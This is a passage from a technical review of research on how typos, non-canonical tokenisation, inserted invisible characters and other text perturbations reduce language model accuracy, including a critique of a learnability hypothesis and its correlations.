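The published *TokSuite* figures allow a rough check of the observation about whole words. The four tokenisers that split the fewest English words (mBERT, Gemma 2, Aya and Phi-3) split 10–16% of them, and the models using them lost 16–19% of their accuracy to English noise. The four that split the most (ByT5, TokenMonster, Comma and Tekken) split 27–87%, and their models lost 10–14%. Across all 14 tokenisers, the rank correlation between the share of words split and the accuracy loss is about −0.7.

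This supports the observation only tentatively. English noise is one of the benchmark's eleven categories, and Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between such measures and overall performance. When they retrained four of the models on identical text, the losses from English noise ranged only from 12% to 15%, and Comma's model no longer had the smallest loss.

Another of their perturbations shows more cleanly that the tokeniser can determine harm. They rewrote questions in special Unicode characters, such as letters inside circles. XGLM's tokeniser converts most of these to ordinary letters before splitting the text, so the model receives nearly the same tokens as for the clean question. It lost 9% of its accuracy, while the other 13 models lost between 58% and 67%. XGLM's tokeniser doesn't convert upside-down letters, and on those the model lost 87%, more than any other.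 These results show that harm depends on the tokens the model receives, but not whether it comes from the number of changed tokens or from their rarity in the training text.

A small token-edit distance doesn't prevent harm either. Replacing "week" with "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of the 14 models answer incorrectly, even though both words are single tokens and the distance is therefore only 1. The misspelling does harm because it is another word with its own meaning.

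### The same tokeniser with less harm

Experiments show large differences in harm between models that share a tokeniser but differ in size or training. Re-segmentation depends only on the tokeniser and the text, so it cannot determine harm by itself.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser. The larger models were more robust to English noise, the category in which typos break up words. It removed 20% of clean accuracy from the model with 300 million parameters, 15% from the one with one billion and 9% from the one with seven billion. Robustness to most other kinds of perturbation hardly changed with size, so the researchers concluded that the tokeniser matters more than scale.

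Commercially developed models with the same tokenisers and far more training lost even less performance. Gemma-2-2B lost 2% to English noise, compared with 16% for the *TokSuite* model that uses its tokeniser. Llama-3.2-1B lost 8%, compared with 15% for its *TokSuite* counterpart. The commercial models also differ from the *TokSuite* versions in training data and other respects, so the gap does not measure the effect of longer training alone. The results do show that a model can learn to answer easy questions correctly despite re-segmentation.

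Tao and colleagues changed the training more directly, by applying contrastive training to eight encoders (models that turn text into vectors). This training teaches a model to give matching sentences similar vectors and other sentences different ones. Under word dropout, the encoders' decay rates were between 2.1 and 9.7 before the training and between 1.41 and 1.57 afterwards. The spread between the encoders fell from 14.3% to 2.8% under word dropout but only from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the encoders' different tokenisers.

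Adding noise to the training data further reduced the harm from character noise. With ordinary contrastive training, a BERT model had a decay rate of 8.4 under character noise. When half of the matching pairs were a clean sentence and a noisy copy of it, the rate fell to 6.2, and retention at a character noise rate of 10% rose from 52% to 59%.

The effect on language models was larger. Tao and colleagues continued training several of them on noisy text and measured JS divergence at a rate of 10%.

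| Further training | JS under character noise | JS under word dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Text with character noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Text with word dropout | 0.17 | 0.15 |

After this training, character noise changed the models' predictions only slightly more than word dropout did, although it still changed several times as many tokens. Training on text with missing words helped against character noise as much as training on misspelt text did, so the models did not specifically need practice with broken-up words. This comparison is approximate, because nine models received character noise and six received word dropout. The spread between models under character noise also rose, from 4.9% to about 12%.

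The benefits for accuracy were less consistent. In a separate experiment that added character noise during instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews rose from 55% to 74% at a character rate of 30%, but its accuracy in classifying clean news articles fell from 76% to 72%.

Training can also expose a model to different splits of correctly spelt words. Chai and colleagues found that BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokeniser's joins during training, made models more resilient to typographical errors. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) pretrained small models on random splits and tested them on the *TokSuite* questions. Accuracy on questions with keyboard errors rose from 29.3% to 41.5%, but these percentages match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, so the gain is only five questions. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. The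 gain on keyboard errors is still consistent with the explanation that part of the harm from a typo comes from a model's unfamiliarity with the resulting pieces.

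## What happens when only the token boundaries change

A typo changes both the spelling of a word and the way the tokeniser splits it, so its harm could come from either change. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the text the same and changing only where it is split. The tokeniser's normal split is called the canonical tokenisation. Any other sequence of tokens from the same vocabulary that spells the same text is a non-canonical tokenisation. If typos do harm because they change the split, non-canonical tokenisations of correctly spelled text should do similar harm.

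*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* illustrates this with the word "revolution" and a vocabulary that contains the whole word, some fragments of it and every individual letter.

| Split | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | revolution | 1 |
| Non-canonical | re, v, ol, ution | 4 |
| One token per character | r, e, v, o, l, u, t, i, o, n | 10 |

A ten-letter word can be split at nine places, so it has up to 2⁹ = 512 possible tokenisations, depending on which fragments are in the vocabulary. The tokeniser produces only one of them, so to test the others, experimenters bypass it and give the model the token sequence directly.

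This method rules out loss of information, because the tokens in each row still spell "revolution". It also keeps the text as common as before. But the model may have rarely received that token sequence, so any harm could come from the number of tokens or from the unfamiliar sequence.

### Arithmetic problems in fragments

Zhuo and colleagues tested models on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, tokenised in two non-standard ways. In one, every character was a separate token. In the other, they cut each word at a random point and ran the tokeniser on each half, so that "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e". Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the problems with normal tokens, 93.5% with random cuts and 91.4% with one token per character. Llama-3.1-70B solved 93.6%, 93.2% and 88.3% in the same three conditions.

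With random cuts, the two models answered about eight and five fewer questions correctly out of roughly 1,300, which could be chance. Single-character tokens reduced accuracy more, but still modestly. The models' responses also contained no comments on the odd tokens and no attempts to restore the normal ones before solving the problem, whereas Qwen3-30B usually corrected misspelt or shuffled words first.

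Performance dropped much more in smaller models. The table compares the performance drop from single-character tokens with the drop from Zhuo and colleagues' typos, which involve four edits to each affected word.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Points lost, one token per character | Points lost, typos in 30% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 5.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 2.6 | 33.8 |
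| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 2.7 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 3.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 6.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 4.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 26.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 34.9 | 41.8 |

In the Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters, splitting every word into single-character tokens lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while typos in fewer than a third of the words lowered it by at least 34. In the smallest model, the two losses are fairly close, so fragmentation alone could account for much of the harm from typos. The loss from single-character tokens is uncertain for Qwen3-1.7B, because its clean accuracy was lower in the typo experiment, at 77.4%. Measured from that baseline, the loss is about 19 points instead of 27.

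The model family matters as well as size. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8% to 69.6% with single-character tokens, about twice the loss of Qwen3-8B.

### Instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks

In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 11 multiple-choice and nine short-answer benchmarks. For random tokenisation, they chose with equal probability among all splits finer than the canonical one. The table gives average retention over the 20 benchmarks and accuracy on GSM8K.

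| Model | Retention, random splits | Retention, one token per character | GSM8K, normal (%) | GSM8K, random splits | GSM8K, one token per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

The three models are similar in size, but OLMo-2 loses about four times as many points on GSM8K as Qwen-2.5 when given single-character tokens. Zheng and colleagues point out that the models with higher clean accuracy were also more robust, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

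Average retention makes the weaker models look more robust than they are, because it does not correct for guessing. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most natural of four continuations, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 28.2% with single-character tokens. That is 41% retention, but 28.2% is about three points above chance.

Harm tended to increase with the number of tokens a text was split into, as the re-segmentation explanation predicts. But some non-canonical splits improved accuracy. Llama-3.1's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, giving 8, 492, 079 and 913, so that the groups always correspond to units, thousands, millions and so on. Accuracy on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. With single-character tokens, the model's accuracy in matching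 computer code to descriptions also rose, from 68.6% to 82.9%.

Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected the new splits to help. On CUTE, an existing test of manipulating letters and words, single-character tokens lowered the same model's score by 15.3 points. Even so, the arithmetic result is hard to reconcile with the idea that harm rises with the number of changed tokens. Regrouping the digits of a ten-digit number can change every token in it, yet regrouping cut the model's errors by more than half.

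### Reading fragments and writing a reply

A base model, which has been pretrained but not tuned further, often responds to fragmented text with nonsense. Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama open-ended requests split into one token per character. At most 32% of the words in the replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear tio hear tio hear". Versions given supervised fine-tuning on instructions wrote much more normal text, and later training stages added less improvement.

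To find out which part of the training was responsible, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B several times, changing one feature at a time. After ordinary fine-tuning, 79% of the words in its replies to fragmented requests were on the list of common words. The share was 7% when they left out the template that marks where the instruction ends and the response begins. It was 18% when they kept the template but replaced each instruction with the opening of the response itself, so that the model learned only to continue a text. The model apparently has to learn that its response is separate from the user's text and need not match that text's style.

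The base models could recognise the fragmented words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words given one character at a time, the base version got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. But neither version could reliably tell a fragmented, correctly spelt word from a real misspelling. The base version scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues infer that both versions treat fragmented text as misspelt. The base model then continues with more misspellings, while the instruction-tuned model answers normally.

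The model therefore learns to read fragments before supervised fine-tuning, which mainly adds the ability to write a normal reply. Another experiment supports this. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* gave OLMo-2 7B Wikipedia passages split into tokens at random, each followed by the same passage in normal tokens. The normal copy had an NLL of about 0.06 nats per token, compared with 2.5 when nothing preceded it. The model could therefore match the fragments to the normal tokens almost perfectly, and this ability grew steadily during pretraining.

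The other experiment, from *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by ten solved examples in normal tokens. Splitting the question into tokens at random lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 71.3% on ARC-Easy's science questions and from 81.4% to 79.5% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. The model only scored answers written in normal tokens, so any tendency to imitate misspellings could do little harm.

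### Boundary changes and typos on the same tasks

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* also compared boundary changes with typos, and its results favour the re-segmentation explanation. The experimenters tested OLMo-2 7B Instruct on 164 HumanEval programming problems, 1,000 GSM8K problems, and GSM8K problems rewritten as Python functions. In one condition, each token had a set probability of being split again at random. In the other, the same probability determined how many tokens received a typo, either a neighbouring key or a doubled letter. The experimenters made 30 altered copies of each problem at each of five probabilities from 0.2 to 1.

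They then calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ copies led to a correct answer. On HumanEval, copies with typos did better than copies with new splits at every value of $k$, and the results on the two GSM8K tasks were broadly similar. They suggest that typos lead to more varied attempts, so at least one is more likely to succeed. But variety can't explain the gap at $k = 1$, where the measure is average accuracy. On HumanEval, splitting correctly spelt text in new ways lowered average accuracy more than adding typos at the same rate.

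The conditions here differ in several ways from those behind the finding that boundary changes do little harm, which this result seems to contradict. OLMo-2 7B was the least robust of Zheng and colleagues' three models. On HumanEval, typos affected only the English description of each problem, while new splits also affected the code. This difference doesn't apply to the ordinary GSM8K problems. Typos and new splits applied at the same rate can also fragment the text by different amounts. A typo changes one letter of a token, whereas a random split can break the token into many pieces, and prompts with new splits were longer on average than prompts with typos.

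The typos were also much milder than Zhuo and colleagues' four edits per word. A direct comparison would need to test models of several sizes on typos and boundary changes that produce the same number of tokens.

Other results in the same paper suggest that OLMo-2 is not representative. On HumanEval, new splits hardly reduced Qwen3-8B's success rate but harmed Pythia 6.9B and Gemma 3 27B considerably more. Gemma is more than three times as large as Qwen3-8B, so a large model is not necessarily robust to boundary changes.

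### Training on random splits

Fine-tuning can make a small model more robust to non-canonical splits. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". After fine-tuning with normal tokens, the model answered 94.0% of normally tokenized test questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the questions were split at random. When the training questions contained one extra split for every two tokens, the model scored 94.8% with normal tokens and only 0.5 points less with random splits.

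Small models therefore have large losses at least partly because they have rarely had to combine fragments, and the losses do not show that the models are too small to do so. However, questions about letters are an unusual task, and the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

Robustness to random splits also doesn't guarantee robustness to every split. When the experimenters searched for the most damaging split of each question, leaving its text unchanged, the small model's accuracy after normal fine-tuning fell from 94% to 6.1%. Training on random splits, drawn uniformly from all splits of a given size, kept accuracy at 69.6% under the same search.

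It is less clear whether this training also protects against typos, because it added only a handful of correct answers on questions with keyboard errors.

### Correct fragments and misspelt ones

Together, these results suggest an argument against the re-segmentation explanation:

- A typo harms a model by changing the spelling, the token boundaries or both.
- Changing only the boundaries costs many large models little.
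- Most of the harm that typos do to these models must therefore come from the changed spelling.

The results of inserting invisible characters into GSM8K problems, reported by Zhuo and colleagues, seem to support this argument. The insertions break each word into single characters and add a token after each one. With one invisible character after each visible one, accuracy fell to 43.4% for Qwen3-30B and 10.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Fragmentation alone accounts for about 3 of the 51 points Qwen lost and 5 of the 84 Llama lost, so the rest of the loss must involve the extra characters.

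But the argument assumes that the effects of spelling and boundaries add up. They may not, because joining the fragments of a split word gives the correct word only if it was spelt correctly. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". If an experimenter split the correct word into "doct" and "or", both versions would be at a token-edit distance of 2 from the single token "doctor". A model that has learned which letters each token contains can recover "doctor" by joining the correct fragments. With the typo, it must also work out that the last two letters, which are inside a single token, are in the wrong order. Boundaries that do no harm to correct text could therefore make misspelt text much harder to repair.

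Zhuo and colleagues found evidence of this when they replaced the invisible characters with the letter "A". Qwen3-30B solved 3.2% of the problems with one "A" after every character, compared with 43.4% with one invisible character. The letter did more harm even though using the same character every time should have made the noise easier to ignore. When they inserted invisible characters, apparently three after each visible one, the model scored 67.1% if they were all the same and 2.2% if they came from a set of 256.

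Zhuo and colleagues found that inserting one "A" per character did much more harm than inserting two. The tokeniser often merged a single "A" with a neighbouring letter, so the original letter no longer had its own token. Two in a row may avoid this by forming a token together. When the researchers forced every character into a separate token, the anomaly disappeared.

This correction changed only the token boundaries and left all the unwanted letters in the text, yet accuracy rose well above 3.2%. On clean text, single-character tokens had lowered the same model's accuracy by 2.7 points. The effect of a boundary change therefore depends on the spelling, so the harm of a typo can't be divided neatly into a part due to spelling and a part due to tokenisation.

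This experiment may exaggerate how much boundaries matter for ordinary typos. An "A" after every character is a regular pattern, which a model can easily ignore once each "A" has its own token. A real typo has no such pattern, so a model may not be able to identify the wrong letter even when every letter is separate. A more direct test would use ordinary typos with single-character tokens, but Zhuo and colleagues did not run one. Evidence from models that always process characters or bytes, such as CANINE and ByT5, is mixed.

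The simplest re-segmentation explanation, that harm depends on how many tokens change, fails for Llama-3.1-70B and for Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters. It fits OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 models below two billion parameters better, since they lose a large share of their accuracy when correctly spelt words are split into fragments. In base models, fragments disrupt writing much more than reading. Training on random splits can remove most of the effect, even in a one-billion-parameter model.

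A narrower version of the hypothesis remains plausible for the larger models. A typo may do more harm when the tokeniser puts wrong letters in the same tokens as correct ones. This would explain differences that token-edit distance misses. For example, if two typos each change one letter and produce the same number of tokens, the one whose wrong letter has its own token should do less harm.

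## Learnability: how easily a model detects the perturbation

Token-edit distance depends only on the text and the tokeniser, but models that receive the same tokens can lose very different amounts of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also account for the model by measuring a perturbation's learnability, which is high if the model can learn to identify the perturbation from little evidence. They hypothesise that a perturbation does more harm to a model when its learnability for that model is high. They measure robustness separately, by training a model only on clean text and then testing it on perturbed text.

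In their slides, Zhang and colleagues reason that a model sensitive to a perturbation learns to identify it from few examples and is also more likely to base its predictions on it. This sensitivity should therefore make the model less robust, even though a human reader who notices noise can try to ignore it.

### The learnability test

For a set of film reviews, the test works as follows:

1. Give every review a random label, 0 or 1, regardless of whether the review is positive or negative.
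2. Perturb each training review labelled 1 with probability $p$, and leave every review labelled 0 as it is.
3. Train the model to predict the random labels.
4. Take the test reviews labelled 1, and measure the model's accuracy on perturbed versions of them and on the clean versions.

Learnability is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{learnability}(p) = A_{\text{perturbed}} - A_{\text{clean}}.$$

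If the model gives label 1 to 90% of the perturbed versions and 40% of the clean ones, learnability is 0.5.

The random labels don't depend on a review's content, so only the perturbation helps predict them. At $p = 1$, it fully determines the label. A model that has learned this gives label 1 to every perturbed version, for an accuracy of 1. It gives label 0 to every clean version, but these reviews all have label 1, so its accuracy there is 0 and the difference between the two accuracies is 1. A model that has learned nothing about the perturbation gives the same answers with or without it, so the difference is 0.

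The test is harder when $p$ is small because the model sees fewer perturbed reviews. With 25,000 training reviews, it would see about 250 perturbed reviews at $p = 0.02$ and only about 12 at $p = 0.001$. Zhang and colleagues used eight probabilities from 0.001 to 1. At $p = 1$, every model identified every perturbation almost perfectly, so differences appear mainly at low probabilities.

They therefore summarise each model's results as the area under the curve of learnability against $p$, with $p$ on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the range from 0.1 to 1 would take up 90% of the axis instead of a third, and hide most of the differences. The published values fit a base-10 logarithm, which gives a maximum area of 3 for a perturbation that a model identifies perfectly at every probability.

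According to the paper's text, the fourth step perturbs all the test reviews labelled 1, but according to its pseudocode, the step perturbs each of them with probability $p$. The results fit the text, because under the pseudocode learnability at $p = 0.001$ could hardly exceed 0.001, whereas the published values at that probability have a standard deviation of 0.182.

### Eight perturbations and four models

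Zhang and colleagues tested TextRNN, a recurrent network without pretraining, and the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three pretrained models from 2018 and 2019. They used 50,000 examples each from IMDB film reviews, Yelp customer reviews and QQP, a dataset of possibly duplicate question pairs. The table shows learnability averaged over the four models. The second column shows how many words are altered in the 12-word sentence the paper uses to illustrate the perturbations.

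| Perturbation | Words altered in the example | IMDB | Yelp | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces added or removed | 3 | 1.361 | 1.504 | 0.601 |
| Words shuffled | 0 (order changes) | 1.424 | 1.345 | 1.306 |
| Punctuation doubled | 0 | 1.495 | excluded | 0.764 |
| Keyboard typos | 1 | 1.578 | 1.479 | 0.808 |
| Random capitals | 4 | 1.716 | 1.677 | 1.150 |
| Abbreviations | 2 | 1.788 | 1.655 | 1.107 |
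| Visually similar letters | 8 | 1.934 | 1.976 | 1.648 |
| Digits for letters | 9 | 2.065 | 2.053 | 1.738 |

Replacing letters with digits and replacing them with visually similar letters are the two most learnable perturbations on all three datasets. The other rankings vary more. Shuffling words ranks second lowest on IMDB but third highest on QQP. Learnability also depends on the model. On IMDB, TextRNN scored 0.594 for shuffled words, while the pretrained models scored between 1.597 and 1.766. For doubled punctuation, TextRNN scored 2.050 and XLNet scored 1.086.

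Zhang and colleagues then compared learnability with robustness across all pairs of model and perturbation. They also measured how much a model gained from data augmentation, which here means adding perturbed copies of the examples to its training set. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

| | IMDB | Yelp | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of model and perturbation | 32 | 28 | 32 |
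| Learnability and robustness | −0.643 | −0.821 | −0.695 |
| Learnability and gain from augmentation | 0.756 | 0.846 | 0.750 |

The perturbations that a model learned to detect most easily therefore tended to harm it most, as the hypothesis predicts. The experiments used small models fine-tuned for one task at a time, so this finding may not hold for the much larger instruction-tuned models in use today.

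Yelp has four fewer pairs because Zhang and colleagues left out doubled punctuation there. Yelp reviews already contain phrases like "The burgers are awesome!!", so a doubled exclamation mark doesn't reliably show that the experimenters altered the review. Leaving it out didn't necessarily strengthen the correlation, because a perturbation that already occurs in the training reviews should be hard to detect and fairly harmless, which would fit the hypothesis.

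The correlation between learnability and the gain from augmentation adds less evidence than it seems to. Robustness is $A^* - A$, accuracy on perturbed text minus accuracy on clean text. The gain is $A^*_{\text{aug}} - A^*$, where $A^*_{\text{aug}}$ is accuracy on perturbed text after augmentation. If augmentation restores nearly all the lost accuracy, $A^*_{\text{aug}}$ is close to $A$, so the gain is approximately robustness with its sign reversed, and anything that correlates with robustness will correlate with the gain in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that more room for improvement is not the whole reason, and that learnability is a common cause of low robustness and large gains. Their correlations are compatible with this explanation but do not show that it is correct.

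### What the random labels establish

The test uses the same logic as a randomised trial in medicine. The experimenters assign labels to the reviews at random, so apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in the perturbation. If they had instead perturbed only the negative reviews and trained the model to tell them from positive ones, the model could have succeeded by noticing words like "awful", and its accuracy would have shown little about the perturbation.

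Zhang and colleagues can therefore interpret learnability as an average treatment effect, the average change in an outcome when a treatment is applied. This is a sound causal claim about the detector. The treatment is the perturbation, and the outcome is whether the trained detector predicts the random label correctly.

The claim does not extend to the model whose robustness Zhang and colleagues measure. That separate model learned the real labels from clean text and was never trained to detect perturbations. They also did not assign learnability at random, so a third factor could produce both the high learnability and the low robustness they found in some pairs of model and perturbation. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal relationship between learnability and robustness.

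Testing whether detectability affects the harm would require making the same perturbation easier or harder for a model to detect and seeing whether the harm changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest contrastive training that gives clean and perturbed texts similar vectors, which should make the perturbation harder to detect. Tao and colleagues later found that such training reduces the harm from character noise, which fits the hypothesis. But the training also makes the perturbation change the model's vectors less, which could reduce the harm even if detectability has no effect.

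### How much the correlation can support

The correlations have $p$-values below 0.001, but the calculation behind them treats the 32 pairs as independent, when they come from only four models and eight perturbations. If leetspeak is unusually harmful and unusually easy to detect for reasons specific to leetspeak, it contributes four points, one per model, that all support the hypothesis.

A stricter test would treat each perturbation as one case. With eight cases, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and with seven, about 0.79. Of the three published values, only Yelp's is large enough. This comparison is rough, because averaging over models could make the correlation stronger or weaker. The three datasets also aren't independent confirmations, since they involve the same models and nearly the same perturbations.

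The models' average learnability on IMDB differs little, from 1.63 for XLNet to 1.74 for TextRNN. Most of the variation in learnability is between perturbations within each model. The correlation is therefore unlikely to have arisen just because one model was both less robust and better at detection in general. Such a difference between models would not explain why a given model suffers more from some perturbations than from others.

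The strength of the relation also depends on $p$. The table gives the IMDB results for each value of $p$ separately. In the last column, learnability is the change in the probability the model gives to the correct label, rather than the change in its accuracy.

| $p$ | Standard deviation of learnability | Correlation with robustness | Same, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.182 | −0.265 | −0.279 |
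| 0.005 | 0.235 | −0.383* | −0.620* |
| 0.01 | 0.263 | −0.530* | −0.567* |
| 0.02 | 0.257 | −0.636* | −0.686* |
| 0.05 | 0.236 | −0.158 | −0.371* |
| 0.1 | 0.241 | −0.162 | −0.288 |
| 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.155 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.252 | 0.294 |

\* Significant at the 5% level.

At $p = 1$, every model detects every perturbation, so learnability hardly varies and the correlation has little meaning. At $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.1$, learnability still varies almost as much as at $p = 0.02$, but the correlation nearly disappears.

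The way the test scores clean reviews may explain this. At $p = 0.05$, about 49% of the clean training reviews have label 1 and 51% have label 0, so the model has almost no basis for labelling a clean review. If it detects every perturbed review, learnability is 1 when it gives label 0 to all clean reviews, but only 0.5 when it gives label 1 to half of them. Once the models detect a perturbation well, much of the remaining variation may therefore reflect arbitrary guesses about clean reviews. The version based on probabilities should be less affected, because an undecided model gives a probability near one half instead of a definite label. Its correlation at $p = 0.05$ is indeed stronger, at −0.371.

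### Severity as a common cause

The perturbations also differ in severity, and more severe ones could be both easier to detect and more harmful. Zhang and colleagues did not make each perturbation alter the same share of words. In their example sentence of twelve words, keyboard typos change one word, substituting visually similar letters changes eight and replacing letters with digits changes nine. This is only one sentence, but the two perturbations that change the most words in it also have the highest learnability on every dataset.

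A perturbation is easier to detect in a review with nine altered words in every twelve than in one with a single altered word in every twelve. The more heavily altered review also leaves a classifier fewer intact words from which to judge the film. Learnability and harm would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Average learnability for spacing changes was 1.361 on IMDB and 0.601 on QQP, which is consistent with this explanation. Film reviews are usually much longer than questions, so the same rule alters more words in each example.

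Severity does not fully explain the learnability differences in the table. Abbreviations change fewer words of the example than random capitals or spacing changes do, but have higher learnability on IMDB. Shuffling changes no words, yet the pretrained models detect it about as easily as they detect typos. A fairer test would apply each perturbation at several rates, match the perturbations on the share of altered words, and check whether learnability still predicts which ones do more harm.

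Another approach is to look for perturbations that are easy to detect but do little harm. Splitting correctly spelt text into single characters is probably one. A model should need very few examples to learn that a long run of one-letter tokens means label 1, yet the change lowered Qwen3-30B's score on arithmetic problems by only 2.7 points. Adding a polite word to the end of a question should also be easy to detect, and in Shimgekar and colleagues' experiment it hardly affected Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy. Nobody appears to have measured the learnability of either change, but if both are as easy to learn as they seem, high learnability is not enough to cause harm.

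Some edits should be nearly impossible to detect and can still do harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of swapping the words "male" and "female". The altered text looks like ordinary text, so a detector has almost nothing to learn, but a classifier that relies on gender may change its prediction. They exclude such perturbations because their test cannot measure them. Their hypothesis therefore covers only perturbations that leave a recognisable trace, so it does not apply to many of the fluent edits that harm models.

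### Features that are easy to extract

Related research supports the idea that models rely on whatever they detect easily. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked which of two features a model uses when both predict the label in its training data. The target feature always determines the correct label. The spurious feature usually occurs with the target but is not a reliable guide to the label.

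They measure how easily a model can extract a feature by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate which examples have the feature, given the model's representations of them. To estimate it, they train a classifier on successively larger amounts of data and add up its losses. The MDL is low if the classifier becomes accurate after few examples, so, like the area under the learnability curve, it reflects how quickly the classifier learns the feature.

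In a synthetic experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of a 2. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, with MDLs of 360 and 290 bits. The network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the target feature's MDL was about 398,000 bits, and the network kept relying on the 2 despite many counterexamples in its training data.

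Lovering and colleagues report significant correlations of the same kind for language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on 20 sets of generated English sentences. Like Zhang and colleagues, they say they have not shown the relationship to be causal. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model relies on that feature more. The same design could test learnability.

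*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 trained with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 had to continue a film review positively if a target feature was present and negatively if it was absent. The harder the target was to extract, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it stopped relying on a spurious feature. In three of the tasks, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. Cruz and colleagues discarded training runs that failed to produce a good policy on prompts with neither feature, so these results describe only successful training.

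Both studies concern features that correlate with the label during training. In a robustness test, the perturbation is absent from training, so the model could not have learned to associate leetspeak with negative reviews. The extractability results make it plausible that a model would rely on a learnable perturbation if it correlated with the label in training, but they don't explain why the model would fail when it first encounters the perturbation at test time.

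A model can also detect a feature without using it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, then fine-tuned them on simple classification tasks. Models with little pretraining could represent linguistic features, but strongly tended to use surface features when either kind would solve the task. Zhang and colleagues' test shows that a model can learn to represent a perturbation, but not whether a classifier trained on clean reviews responds to that representation.

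Nobody appears to have replicated Zhang and colleagues' correlation on large language models. The nearest recent work is by Chan and colleagues, who compare perturbations by their effects on a model's output, hidden states and attention heads. These measures describe how a model reacts to a perturbation, not how quickly it learns to detect one. The amount of training required may be one reason for the gap. With four models, eight perturbations, eight probabilities and three random starting points, the learnability test takes 768 training runs for each dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest a version that needs fewer runs because it uses only $p = 0.02$, where learnability had a correlation of 0.816 with the full measure.

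### One invisible character or 256

The closest thing to a test of the learnability hypothesis on a larger model is an experiment that Zhuo and colleagues ran for a different purpose. They inserted invisible characters into arithmetic problems. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted character was the same and 2.2% when the characters were chosen at random from a set of 256. The hypothesis appears to predict the opposite result, because a single repeated character seems easier to recognise.

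The paper does not give the number of insertions behind these two figures, but its other results narrow it down. With the full set of 256 and thinking mode off, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% with one insertion after each visible character, 4.7% with two and 2.6% with three. With thinking mode on, it scored 57.5%, 7.0% and 2.2%. The 2.2% therefore fits only three insertions with thinking mode on, although the paper labels the comparison as thinking mode off. The repeated character does less harm whether the 67.1% comes from three insertions or one, but the size of the difference changes. With three, variety accounts for about 65 points. With one, the difference is about 24 points, because the fair comparison is with 43.4%.

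This result may contradict the hypothesis, depending on the outcome of a learnability test that Zhuo and colleagues did not run. The varied characters may be almost as easy to learn as the repeated one. A problem of 240 visible characters, with three random insertions after each, would have 720 insertions and include about 240 of the 256 possible characters. A model trained on even one such problem would have seen nearly the whole set, and none of these characters normally occurs in arithmetic problems. Both perturbations would therefore probably be close to maximally learnable. The hypothesis would then predict similar harm from each, which still conflicts with the difference of 65 points.

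Zhuo and colleagues suggest that more varied noise has a pattern that is harder for the model to recognise and remove. Their results with irregular spacing partly support this. Where the table gives a range, the number of inserted characters varied at random within it.

| Insertions after each visible character | Accuracy, thinking mode off (%) | Accuracy, thinking mode on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 43.4 | 57.5 |
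| 0 to 2 | 25.8 | 45.7 |
| Exactly 2 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 1 to 3 | 5.5 | 8.9 |

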